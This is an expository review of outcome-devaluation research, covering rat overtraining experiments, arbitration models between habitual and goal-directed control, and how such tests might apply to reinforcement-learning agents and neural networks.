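# Whether extended training makes artificial agents insensitive to outcome devaluation

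## The devaluation test and what overtraining did to rats, 1981 to 2003

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory test of why an animal performs an action. An experimenter trains the animal to perform the action for a reward, separately makes the reward worthless, and then observes whether the action continues. If a rat that has learned to press a lever for food stops pressing once the food disgusts it, the rat was pressing to get the food, and psychologists call the pressing goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit, meaning that the lever triggers the movement regardless of the food's current value.

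Some rats have stopped pressing after the outcome was devalued, while others have carried on. For some time the amount of practice seemed to explain the difference, since the rats that carried on had been pressing for longer. Artificial neural networks also learn actions from reward, and engineers often keep training them well after they have mastered a task, which raises the question of whether long training has the same effect on them. Answering it requires care about what the rat experiments measured.

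The devaluation test grew out of an old disagreement about how rewards affect behavior. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, now more than a century old, holds that a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal has just made in it. The animal keeps no record of the outcome itself. Edward Tolman and others held that animals act on expectations about what their actions will bring. Smith and Graybiel (2014) explain in *Investigating habits* how devaluation distinguishes between these two ideas. When an outcome changes in value, an action based on expecting that outcome should change too, while a reflex-like response should not.

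### The 1981 experiment, step by step

The first attempts to show that devaluing food reduces rats' lever pressing, in the 1970s and in 1980, all failed because the rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Adams and Dickinson (1981) were the first to succeed, and *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) uses their experiment as its model case.

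Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and delivered the other kind regardless of what the rats did. They then removed the lever, let each rat eat one of the two kinds, and injected it with lithium chloride to make it ill. They repeated this until the rat refused that kind of pellet. Finally, they put the lever back and counted presses without delivering any pellets. Rats that had become averse to the pellet they used to earn pressed less than rats that had become averse to the other kind.

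Every part of this procedure closes off some other explanation.

Removing the lever during the illness matters because a rat that fell ill after pressing might learn to avoid the lever itself. That would be punishment, and it would not show whether the rat connected the lever with a particular food. With the lever gone, the illness can affect pressing only through the food.

Experimenters continue the procedure until the rat refuses the pellet, to check that the devaluation worked. A rat that still likes the food somewhat has good reason to keep pressing the lever for it.

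The test withholds food so that the rat cannot learn from tasting the spoiled pellets during the test. If the lever still delivered them, the rat would press, taste one, find it revolting and press less next time. Thorndike's mechanism could produce that decline without any knowledge of outcomes. When no food arrives, whatever the rat does differently must come from what it learned before the test began. Animal researchers call this an extinction test, because a response that earns nothing gradually dies out. "Test without feedback" is a plainer name and applies better to machines.

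The test needs a comparison group because all rats press less as an unrewarded session goes on, and a recent illness might make any rat sluggish. In the two-pellet design, both groups have eaten both foods and had the same illness. They differ only in whether the food they now find disgusting is the one the lever used to deliver. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes another control used in the original report, a group that had the same pellets and the same illness but at separate times.

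Later experiments suggested that rats may also need to taste the food again after the illness before they stop working for it. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and were made ill once straight afterwards. They kept pressing in the next day's test unless they had tasted the sugar water again in between. The illness had apparently created an aversion, but the rats had to taste the sugar water again to learn that they now disliked it, a process Balleine and Dickinson call incentive learning. The repeated pairings of 1981 would have provided the extra tasting. Robert Rescorla disputed that this step is always necessary, having found devaluation effects without it in rats that chose between a lever and a chain. The answer seems to depend on how close the action is to the food. An animal may therefore keep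 responding after devaluation because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the food, and in a test this looks the same as habit.

### What longer training did

Adams (1982) varied how much training rats received on various ratio schedules, in which food depends on the number of presses. Perez and Dickinson credit that work with the first report that pressing becomes independent of the food's value as practice accumulates. In Smith and Graybiel's summary, animals whose training stopped soon after they had learned the task worked less once the food lost its value. Overtrained animals, which experimenters had trained "over and over" long after they reached the initial criterion, kept working for it.

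Two later experiments usually stand beside Adams's as confirmation, and both turn out to be less simple than the citation suggests.

Dickinson and colleagues (1995) compared rats that had earned 120 food rewards with rats that had earned 360. They trained the rats hungry and then tested some of them well fed, which lowers the value of food more gently than illness does. As with illness, the change had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rat had first eaten the pellets while it was not hungry. After the shorter training, well-fed rats with that experience pressed less than hungry ones, but after the longer training the experience made no difference.

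A second experiment in the same paper traced the overtrained rats' resistance to devaluation to their longer experience of eating the pellets while hungry, rather than to their longer experience of pressing for them. In a third, the researchers gave overtrained rats more of the pellets while they were well fed, and devaluation again affected their pressing. A habit in the strict sense should not depend on how much the animal has learned about the food's new value. These rats resemble a person with hundreds of good memories of a restaurant who needs more than one bad meal to change their mind. An amount of devaluation that is enough for a briefly trained animal may be too little for an overtrained one, so an experimenter who gives both the same amount can mistake the overtrained animal's continued pressing for habit.

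Killcross and Coutureau (2003), which Perez and Dickinson list among the independent replications, tests this point more cleanly. Each rat learned to press one lever for food pellets in one box and another for sugar solution in a second, quite different-looking box. It earned about 500 rewards on one lever over some twenty sessions, and 50 on the other over at most five. By the end, the rats made 14.9 presses a minute on the overtrained lever and 8.1 on the lightly trained one. To devalue one of the foods, the experimenters let each rat eat its fill of it for an hour, then immediately gave the rat a 15-minute test in each box, with no food. Two days later they repeated the procedure with the other food.

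Ten of the rats had surgery that caused no brain damage, so their results bear on normal learning. These rats pressed the lightly trained lever less when they had just eaten their fill of the food it used to earn. They pressed the overtrained lever at least as much after filling up on its own food as after filling up on the other food. The interaction between training and devaluation was statistically significant (F(1,9) = 5.6, p < 0.05), though ten animals is a small sample for such a well-known result.

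Two checks showed that the same rats had registered the devaluation. Given both foods after the test, they ate about four times as much of the one they had not just filled up on. During the test, they also visited the food tray less often when they were full of the food used in that box, and this was as true in the overtrained box as in the other. In the overtrained box, then, the loss of value reduced the rats' tray visits but did not change their pressing.

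The other rats had damage to one of two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. Rats without a working infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive to devaluation on both levers, overtraining included. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex were insensitive on both, even after 50 rewards. All groups had learned to press at the same speed. If removing a piece of tissue leaves an overtrained rat sensitive, then overtraining as such need not wipe out what the rat knows about its food. It is more likely that the knowledge survives and something else takes over the pressing. (How control passes from one to the other, which modellers call arbitration, is a question with its own literature.)

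The design has a weakness that matters for anyone who wants to copy it, which is that the amount and type of training changed together. On the overtrained lever, rats earned the first 450 or so rewards on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the last 50 on a ratio schedule. The lightly trained lever was on ratio schedules throughout. Interval schedules make rats insensitive to devaluation even without long training, as the next experiments show.

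Even in this early period, extended training did not always make rats insensitive to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found no effect of the amount of training. Dickinson and colleagues later suggested that this was because each rat worked several levers or chains for several foods, which might have kept it attentive to which action brought which food. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known. Killcross and Coutureau kept their two presses in separate boxes partly because of it. More recently, *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reported that rats were still goal-directed after extended training on the kind of schedule Adams had used. Laboratories have also had trouble producing the shift to insensitivity in people.

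### Ratio against interval, one lever against two

On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance, n, of producing a reward. A rat that presses B times a minute earns Y = nB rewards a minute, so doubling its pressing doubles its rewards. On an interval schedule, each reward becomes available only after some time has passed, and pressing faster than that is wasted effort. A common formula is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait for the next reward and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. Researchers dispute the exact form but agree that the curve flattens as B increases.

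On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in twenty, a rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its rewards from 0.5 to 1 a minute. On an interval schedule with an average wait of one minute, and with a = 1 for illustration, the same change raises its rewards only from 0.91 to 0.95 a minute, which a rat could hardly notice.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) tested whether the type of reward schedule affects sensitivity to devaluation. They trained one group of rats on an interval schedule and a second group on a ratio schedule that rewarded each press with the same probability. After devaluation, only the ratio rats pressed less. They then gave interval rats food at the same rate per minute as ratio rats, and again only the ratio rats responded to devaluation. Neither rewards per press nor rewards per minute could therefore explain the difference. Perez and Dickinson point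 out that the failed studies before 1981 had all used interval schedules, while the 1981 study used a ratio schedule.

Smith and Graybiel treat overtraining as one of several ways to produce a habit, and not a necessary one. The methods they list for encouraging habits include spreading training over many sessions, giving more rewards and loosening the connection between each action and its reward. Lengthening training often changes some of these too, at least the number of rewards.

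Unlike overtraining, a choice between actions with different results can keep rats goal-directed. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained one group with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Devaluing one food reduced pressing on its lever, even when the test offered only that lever. A second group had the same schedule and the same two foods, but earned one food by pressing a single lever and received the other for free. Those rats pressed just as much whether the experimenters had devalued the earned food or the free food.

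Most simulated agents constantly choose among several actions. When those actions lead to different rewards, the agents' situation is closer to that of the two-lever rats. A designer who wants a habit to form would do better to start with one rewarded action and one kind of reward.

### Ignoring the news and relearning slowly

People use "inflexible" for two different failings, immediate insensitivity and slow relearning, and the devaluation test measures only the first. An agent shows immediate insensitivity if its behaviour does not change at the first test after devaluation, before it has had any chance to relearn. It relearns slowly if it needs more new experience than another agent before its behaviour adjusts to a changed reward.

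In an experiment in the 2005 paper by Balleine and colleagues, sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever in order, with half the rats doing them in the reverse order. They worked first for water and then, for a single 30-minute session, for sugar water. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill directly after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sugar water. The next day, all the rats had a test without feedback. Those that had fallen ill directly after the session did less of the second action, the one nearest to the reward, than the others did. The two groups did not differ on the first action, so by the standard of the test that action was insensitive to devaluation.

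Two days later the researchers let the actions earn sugar water again. At first both groups worked at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both actions. The same rats were therefore insensitive to devaluation on the first action initially, yet relearned fast. If the researchers had run only this session and averaged over it, they would have recorded a devaluation effect on both actions and missed that the first action needed fresh experience to change.

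Overtraining did not cause this result, since these rats had worked for sugar water only once. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test did perform the first action less, so the earlier rats had not learned that the sugar water was now worth less to them.

The opposite is also possible. An agent might adjust as soon as it learns that a reward has lost its value, because it works out what each action leads to, yet still need many examples to learn that a lever now leads somewhere new. Evidence that long training slows relearning is therefore not evidence that it makes an agent insensitive to devaluation. Much of the work on neural networks concerns relearning, so this distinction determines how much of that work applies.

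### The same terms for machines

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. The learner, called an agent, receives observations and picks actions, and the reward is a number that arrives after an action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action it might take, based on what it observes. In a neural network, the policy depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Freezing the weights stops these changes, so a test without feedback can be stricter for a network than for a rat, which keeps learning during the test (for example, that pressing the lever no longer brings a reward). A network with a memory of recent events can still react to missing rewards while its weights are frozen, so it must still be compared with a non-devalued copy.

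Researchers commonly pair habit and goal-directed action with two standard ways of choosing an action, model-free and model-based respectively. A model-free agent keeps a running average, Q, of the reward each action has brought in each situation. After every press it applies Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward just received and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If one press in twenty brings a pellet worth 1, Q settles near 0.05, but the agent does not store the fact that the reward was a pellet. A model-based agent stores separately that a press brings a pellet one time in twenty and that a pellet is worth 1, and multiplies the two numbers when it has to choose.

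If the pellet becomes worthless, the model-based agent computes 0.05 × 0 = 0 and no longer has a reason to press. The model-free agent still has Q = 0.05. According to Perez and Dickinson, model-free values can adjust only when the agent experiences the devalued outcome again as a result of its own action. At that point r is 0, and the average begins to fall.

A habit does not have to be a stored value, though. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposes that the brain's goal-directed system learns how much reward each action brings, while its habit system learns only which action the animal usually takes in a given situation. The habit system learns by copying the goal-directed system's choices, without using reward. This kind of habit is more like a neural network's policy, which can strongly favor an action without estimating its value. Both kinds of habit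 give the same result in the devaluation test, because neither depends on the outcome's current value.

"Longer training" is less clearly defined for a machine than for a rat. It can mean more environment steps, each a round of observing and acting, or more gradient updates, each an adjustment of the weights. The two counts can differ greatly because many agents store their experience and learn from the same step repeatedly. A third option is to count only the training after performance has levelled off, which is closest to what overtraining means in animal work.

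Even in the rat studies, extended training did not always mean further practice of an action already fully learned. In Killcross and Coutureau's experiment, rats with intact brains at first pressed the lightly trained lever about 2 times a minute. By the end of training they pressed it about 9 times a minute, compared with 15 on the overtrained lever. They had probably not reached their maximum rate on the lightly trained lever, so the experiment partly compared a half-learned action with a fully learned one. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with a network by saving one copy when performance first levels off and another after many times as much training. The two copies then perform the task about equally well, so a difference between them after devaluation cannot come from a difference in skill.

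News of a devaluation can reach a network by three routes:

- Observation: what the agent sees at the test shows that the outcome has lost its value.
- Goal input: a separate channel into the network specifies what to pursue at present, and the experimenter changes its setting.
- Weight update: the experimenter trains the network on the spoiled outcome alone, away from the action that earns it, and then freezes the weights.

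The rat procedures have rough counterparts in artificial agents. Feeding a rat until it is full changes its bodily state at the time of the test, which resembles a change in an agent's observations. Teaching a rat an aversion changes its brain, which resembles a weight update. With either method, the experimenter then needs some equivalent of the feeding check, such as offering the outcome directly to the network to see whether it now declines.

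### Why the briefly trained agent has to be sensitive first

Sensitivity to devaluation can be scored as D, which is 1 minus the ratio of the pressing rate after devaluation to the rate without it. D is 0 for an agent whose pressing rate is unchanged and 1 for an agent that stops pressing. The ratio adjusts for overtrained animals' tendency to press faster to begin with. A training-length effect means that D is larger for the briefly trained copy of an agent than for the extensively trained one.

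If an experimenter devalues a purely model-free agent's reward while its observation stays the same, its weights are frozen and it has no goal input, the agent receives no information about the change. Its policy is a function of the observation and the weights, so its action probabilities cannot change and D is 0, whether it was trained for a thousand steps or a billion. An experimenter who tested only the long-trained copy might well conclude that overtraining had made it habitual, although the briefly trained copy would also have kept working for the worthless reward.

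Adding an input that signals the outcome's value does not by itself make an agent sensitive to devaluation. If the value stayed the same throughout training, the input never varied, and the network had no chance to learn what a change in it means. Such an agent may be insensitive from the start. An agent trained with the outcome at different values can learn, through model-free updates alone, to press when the input marks the food as good and to hold back when it marks the food as bad. Knowing that an agent is model-free is therefore enough to predict the test result only when the agent receives no information about the change in value.

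The question about overtraining therefore applies only to agents that respond to devaluation after brief training, whether they predict outcomes or have learned to use a signal of their value. The rats of 2003 showed this response on the lightly trained lever. For a machine, a briefly trained copy has to show it. If that copy scores a D of 0, longer training has no sensitivity to remove.

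## Models of when training hands control to habit, from 2005

Killcross and Coutureau's results suggest that an overtrained rat still knows what its food is worth. If so, a model has to explain why the rat stops acting on that knowledge. Most modellers give the animal two ways of choosing an action and an arbitration rule for when control passes from one to the other with practice. If the rule is precise enough to simulate, researchers can also use it to predict when long training should not produce a habit, and to identify the parts a neural network would need for the same explanation to apply.

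### Acting on the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, simulated a rat with two controllers that learn the same task in parallel. The model-based controller values an action by following its possible consequences forward, which Daw and colleagues call tree search. The model-free controller relies on stored, or cached, values.

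The simulated rat faces a lever and a food tray. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray, and the rat gets the pellet if it then goes to the tray. Any other order of actions earns nothing.

Both controllers estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. Each stores a probability distribution over the possible values rather than a single best guess. The variance of this distribution is the controller's uncertainty, which is low when experience has established the value precisely. A reward can be unreliable without the controller being uncertain, because once a controller has established that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it has no uncertainty left about that probability.

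For each action, the simulated rat uses whichever estimate has the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

Both controllers start with equal variance. The tree controller's variance falls faster because tree search extracts more information from each trial. Once the rat has found a pellet in the tray, tree search can immediately raise the value of pressing the lever, because the controller has already recorded that pressing leads to a full tray. The cached value of pressing rises only when the rat presses again and reaches a situation whose own cached value has already risen, so a pellet's effect on cached values spreads backwards one step at a time.

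Practice does not remove one source of error in tree search. An animal cannot follow every branch, so it takes short cuts, and Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that adds to the variance at every step of the search. Reading out a stored number adds no such noise. Both controllers also give less weight to old observations, because the world may have changed since, so neither variance ever reaches zero.

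Early in training, a shortage of data makes the cached value less reliable than tree search, which is noisy, so tree search determines whether the rat presses. Later, the cached value is little affected by a shortage of data, but tree search is still noisy, so the cached value takes control. If an experimenter then spoils the food, the value that tree search gives to pressing drops immediately, but the rat no longer acts on that value.

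Some invented numbers illustrate the balance. Let n be the number of recent rewarded trials that still count for an action. Suppose limited data add a variance of 0.1/n to the tree estimate and 0.3/n to the cached one, and each step of search adds 0.002 to the tree estimate's variance. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food and entering the tray is one. Suppose also that forgetting limits n to 60, or to 30 per lever if the rat divides its time between two levers.

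| Action | n | Tree variance | Cached variance | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 10 | 0.014 | 0.030 | Tree: sensitive |
| Lever, extended training | 60 | 0.0057 | 0.0050 | Cached: insensitive |
| Tray entry, extended training | 60 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | Tree: sensitive |
| One of two levers, extended training | 30 | 0.0073 | 0.0100 | Tree: sensitive |

With these numbers, the cached estimate controls behavior once 0.2/n is smaller than the search noise. For a single lever, that happens after 50 rewards. For the tray, it would take 100, but forgetting stops the count at 60. With two levers, the count stops at 30 for each. More training therefore never produces a habit for the tray or with two levers.

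Daw and colleagues ran 250 simulations with one lever and 1,000 with two levers that gave different foods, and found the same pattern. The mechanism in these simulations could also explain why Colwill and Rescorla found no effect of training length.

The evidence from rats is weaker for tray visits than for lever presses. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that, in the experiment they modelled, the fall in tray visits after devaluation was statistically significant only when they pooled rats with and without brain damage. Few other studies had reported on tray visits after extended training. Daw and colleagues also aimed to explain the general pattern and did not fit the model closely to response rates. A model built to reproduce a known pattern gains little support from doing so, and its new predictions are a better test of it.

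One of those predictions is that model-based control should last longer when rewards or consequences shift unexpectedly. Such shifts make old data less useful, which favors the controller that makes better use of scarce data. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, suggests that continual uncertainty of this kind could explain why model-based control persisted in an experiment with changing mazes. Training that keeps varying the task may therefore never produce a habit, however long it lasts.

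After illness, rats may need to taste a food again before they stop working for it, a process called incentive learning. Daw and colleagues propose that this extra tasting reduces the tree controller's uncertainty about what the food is worth, which lets tree search regain control from the cached value. Their proposal predicts that rats whose caching system has been disabled should not need the extra tasting. It would also fit the overtrained rats of 1995, whose pressing became sensitive again after they had eaten more of the pellets while well fed.

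### Paying for the time it takes to think

Daw and colleagues' model runs tree search on every trial, because the rat has to compare the variances of both estimates before choosing one. Forming a habit therefore saves the rat no time. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013) point out in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* that this makes it hard to see why a habit system would have evolved.

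Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explained the shift to habit by the time deliberation takes. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look from one arm to the other before they choose, but they do so much less after long training. Keramati and colleagues interpreted these pauses as deliberation. In their model, the goal-directed system is slow but accurate, while the habit system responds immediately from stored values. The animal deliberates about an action only when the expected benefit of deliberating exceeds the reward it could have earned in the same time.

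Deliberation is useful only if it changes the animal's choice. To work out how likely that is, the habit system stores an average value Q(a) for each action a, together with a spread around that average. Call the action with the highest average a₁ and the runner-up a₂. If deliberation were to reveal that the true value of a is x, the gain G would be:

- Q(a₂) − x, if a is a₁ and x turns out to be lower than Q(a₂), because the animal would switch to a₂.
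- x − Q(a₁), if a is any other action and x turns out to be higher than Q(a₁), because the animal would switch to a.
- 0 in every other case, because the animal would do what it was going to do anyway.

The animal does not know x before it deliberates, so it averages the gain over all the values that the habit system considers possible. The result is the value of perfect information, or VPI:

VPI(a) = E[G(x)] = ∫ G(x) p(x) dx

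Here p(x) is the habit system's probability distribution for the value of a. Deliberating takes time τ and forgoes an average reward of R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time. After each reward r, the animal updates this average by R̄ ← (1 − η)R̄ + ηr, where η is a small number. The animal deliberates about a if VPI(a) > R̄τ, and otherwise uses the stored average Q(a).

Keramati and colleagues have to leave the goal-directed system out of this calculation, because using that slow system to decide whether to deliberate would waste the time that the rule is meant to save. As a result, information that reaches only the goal-directed system cannot prompt the animal to deliberate.

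### A worked example

Suppose a rat's stored values put pressing the lever 0.3 above its next best option. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only the value of pressing is uncertain and that its distribution is normal. The standard deviation of the difference, σ, is then the standard deviation of that one value. With d for the difference, the integral becomes:

VPI = σφ(d/σ) − dΦ(−d/σ)

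In this formula, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

If σ is 0.4 early in training, d/σ is 0.75 and the gain is 0.4 × 0.301 − 0.3 × 0.227, or about 0.05. This is the 23 per cent chance that pressing is actually the worse choice, multiplied by the average shortfall when it is, 0.23.

If σ is 0.05 after long training, the difference is six standard deviations. The chance that the rat prefers the wrong action is then about one in a billion, and the expected gain is practically zero.

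If deliberation takes 0.08 of a time step and the rat earns 0.25 per step on average, it gives up 0.02 in reward each time it deliberates. The rat therefore deliberates early in training and stops when σ falls to about 0.28, while its estimate of what pressing is worth is still rough. A habit can form well before the stored values are precise, as long as one action's value is clearly the highest.

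Suppose an experimenter now makes the overtrained rat ill after it eats the pellets, away from the lever. The goal-directed system learns that a pellet is worth −1. The stored value of pressing and its standard deviation do not change, so the expected gain from deliberating is still practically zero and the rat still does not deliberate. This is immediate insensitivity in the strict sense, because the rat has learned the pellet's new value but does not use it.

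A higher reward rate would make the rat stop deliberating earlier in training. If it earned twice as much per step, it would give up 0.04 in reward by deliberating, so it would stop once σ fell to about 0.36. Boedecker and colleagues built on this link in a model meant to explain why people promised large rewards can do worse at tasks that need flexible thinking.

### The simulated rats of 2011

Keramati and colleagues tested their model on the same lever-and-tray task as Daw and colleagues. A simulated rat earned a reward of 1 by pressing the lever and then entering the tray, after which it began again. Some simulated rats had 40 training trials and others had 240. Keramati and colleagues then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1 in the goal-directed system but left the habit values unchanged, because a rat neither presses the lever nor visits the tray while it is being made ill. They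 then tested the simulated rats without food and averaged the results over 3,000 runs.

After 40 trials, deliberating still had an expected net gain, so the probability of pressing fell immediately after devaluation to 50 per cent, equal to that of going straight to the tray. In the longer training, deliberation stopped after almost 100 trials. By 240 trials the simulated rats were acting on stored values, so devaluation did not sharply change their pressing.

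The drop after moderate training is small. Even before devaluation, the simulated rats chose the better action at most about 60 per cent of the time, because of how the model turns values into choices. A fall from 60 to 50 per cent gives a D of only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means that pressing stops altogether. Keramati and colleagues note that a different exploration setting would produce stronger preferences.

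The habit also wore off during the test. Because no food arrived, the average reward fell towards zero, so the rats lost less by taking time to deliberate. The stored values of the two actions moved closer together, which raised the expected gain from deliberating. Once this gain exceeded the loss, the rats began to deliberate again and their choices adjusted to the spoiled food. The first few trials of a test are therefore the ones to examine. Keramati and colleagues compared the ten trials before devaluation with the ten after it.

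With two levers that earned different but equally valuable foods, the simulated rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after 240 trials. This follows from the formula, in which the expected gain is about 0.4σ when the difference d is 0. A standard deviation of 0.1 then gives a gain of 0.04, twice the cost in the worked example, but with a difference of 0.3 it gives only 0.00004. Forgetting keeps the standard deviation from shrinking to zero, so a rat with two equally good levers always has some reason to think about which is better.

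### Where the rules disagree

Both models explain why a choice between two levers can protect against habit. In Daw and colleagues' model, it does so because experience is divided among more actions, leaving less for each; in Keramati and colleagues' model, it does so because the two levers have similar values. If one lever is clearly more valuable than the other, only Daw and colleagues' rule still predicts sensitivity to devaluation after extensive training.

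Anthony Dickinson's older theory, from 1985, makes a third set of predictions. In this theory, an animal remains goal-directed as long as it experiences a connection between how fast it works and how much it earns. Early in training, the animal earns more rewards as it presses faster. Once it presses at a steady high rate, there is little variation from which to learn the connection, and its behavior becomes habitual.

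Keramati and colleagues compared what the three accounts predict after extensive training:

| Available actions | Dickinson (1985) | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
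| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The accounts differ only in the second and fourth rows, and in 2011 Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment on either. The pair of unequal actions is the more useful case for work on artificial agents, where training commonly ends with one action valued well above the rest. It also refines the advice to begin with a single rewarded action, because under Keramati and colleagues' rule a second action does no harm if it is plainly worse.

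Keramati and colleagues also proposed a maze experiment to test whether the goal-directed system's own uncertainty affects arbitration. An experimenter would train a rat moderately to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then place it in that arm a few times with the food missing or arriving at random. This would make the rat less sure of what it will find there without giving it any practice at the fork. The rat would then start from the opposite end of the maze. A goal-directed rat should head for the arm where it had found food, while a rat following habit should make the same turn as before and end up in the other arm. If the added uncertainty made rats follow habit, that would be evidence for Daw and colleagues' rule and against Keramati and colleagues'.

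Experiments with people support one half of the account that the two models share. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people whose choices during training showed signs of model-based learning were more likely to respond to devaluation afterwards. It found no separate relationship between sensitivity to devaluation and signs of model-free learning. Weak model-based learning may therefore be enough to make people look habitual, without a strong model-free system taking over. The experiments compared individuals and did not vary the length of training, so they do not show whether practice moves anyone from one kind of control to the other.

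### Combining habits and goals without an arbiter

In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) object that evidence for a separate arbiter in the brain is still limited. They also consider the models' choice times unrealistic. Daw and colleagues' model implies that habitual and goal-directed choices take equally long, while Keramati and colleagues' simulated rats switch abruptly from very slow choices to very fast ones.

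Their alternative combines habits and goals in a single decision. Each possible response has a preference score that rises or falls in small steps, and the agent makes the first response whose score crosses a threshold. Habit sets the starting score. At each step, the agent considers one goal, such as food or rest, and each response's score changes according to how well the response serves that goal. A strong habit starts a response's score so close to the threshold that goals have little chance to affect the choice.

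In this model, habit strength H depends only on how many times the agent has made a response, regardless of what the response earned. Each response updates H by the rule H ← H + 0.04(1 − H), so H rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1, which is also the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of 40 with 240 trials in 500 simulations, using a lever that delivered food 60 per cent of the time, and devalued the food by setting its importance to zero. After 40 trials, habit strength was just under 0.75, leaving about a quarter for goals to make up, and agents with devalued food soon pressed much less than the others. After 240 trials, habit strength was very close to 1, and the two groups pressed at similar rates. The difference became small at around 170 trials, but agents with devalued food still nearly always pressed slightly less.

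Starting near the threshold does not by itself produce a press once the food has lost its importance. The model also includes ten goals that neither pressing nor resting can satisfy, such as finding a mate in an empty cage. The agent never becomes completely certain that pressing is useless for these goals, so considering one of them still raises the score for pressing slightly, which is enough to trigger a habitual response.

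The result depends on how much uncertainty the agent keeps. The model reproduced the overtraining effect only when the parameter controlling forgetting was roughly between 0.05 and 0.15. Below that range, pressing fell after devaluation even with extensive training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people in a laboratory have a low value of this parameter, since they know that pressing a key for a drink will not serve their other goals.

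With two levers for two foods, each habit strength stayed around 0.5 because the responses competed, and the agents remained sensitive to devaluation. The model also predicts that decisions slow down after devaluation even when the agent still makes the habitual response, because there is less to push that response's score over the threshold. Measuring decision time could therefore reveal an effect of devaluation that counting presses would miss. Zhang and colleagues did not test their model against the arbitration models on real data and do not claim that it fits better.

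### What a trained network has and lacks

A feed-forward network computes action probabilities by passing its observation through a fixed series of layers. It does the same calculation, in the same amount of time, whether the situation is familiar or strange. If such a network is the whole agent, there is no second, slower controller and no arbiter to choose between controllers. The action probabilities may become more extreme with training, but the agent doesn't use them to decide whether to do more computation.

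Neither arbitration model therefore predicts that longer training will make a single feed-forward policy less sensitive to devaluation. If an experiment found such an effect, it would need another explanation and would not show that the network had developed two systems like a rat's. If an experiment found no effect, that would not be evidence against the models of the rat.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, combined a fast neural policy with a slower planner and trained a third component, the arbiter, to choose between them. The agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. Each movement takes one unit of time, and planning k moves ahead takes a further αk, where α sets how slow the planner is. The fast policy is a group of networks trained on the same task. The arbiter receives the distance to the goal, its own recent choices, and a measure of the networks' uncertainty, which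 for continuous movements is how much they disagree. The paper cites Keramati and colleagues among the work on how people trade speed against deliberation.

In one experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept improving the fast policy by training it to imitate the planner's solutions. As it improved, the arbiter moved towards using it all the time. This resembles the shift that Keramati and colleagues proposed for rats. Here, the agent learned its arbitration rule from a penalty on time.

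Labiosa and Hanna varied the planning delay, the skill of the fast policy and the randomness of the environment, but not the value of the goal. The arbiter's inputs suggest that devaluing the goal would not trigger planning in a familiar place, because the networks would still agree with one another. An extensively trained agent would then head for the worthless goal, while a briefly trained one, whose networks still disagreed, would plan and could take the new value into account. Their design would be well suited to testing this prediction, provided that the planner receives the new value and the fast policy does not.

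An agent can plan without a separate planning component. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. The network learned from rewards to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, without being given a planning procedure. After 100 million steps of training, it solved 94.2 per cent of new levels. When made to wait five steps before moving, it solved a further 5.3 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, and the plan that researchers read from its internal activity became more accurate with each step of waiting.

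Such a network can use extra time to deliberate even though it has only one set of weights. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the effect of extra thinking time depends on how long the network has trained and on the difficulty of the level. Both works measured success at puzzles whose goal stayed the same, so neither shows whether a longer-trained network would respond less to a change in the goal's value.

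Agents that use stored predictions can also be sensitive to devaluation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that stores how often it expects to reach each future situation and, separately, the value of each situation. To value its present position, it multiplies each expectation by the value of that situation and adds up the results. If pressing leads to one pellet and the pellet's value changes from 1 to −1, the product changes from 1 to −1 immediately, without any search. The agent adjusts more slowly when a lever starts to lead somewhere new, because its stored expectations are then wrong. Such an agent chooses quickly and is still sensitive to devaluation, which removes most of the reason that Keramati and colleagues give for switching to habit.

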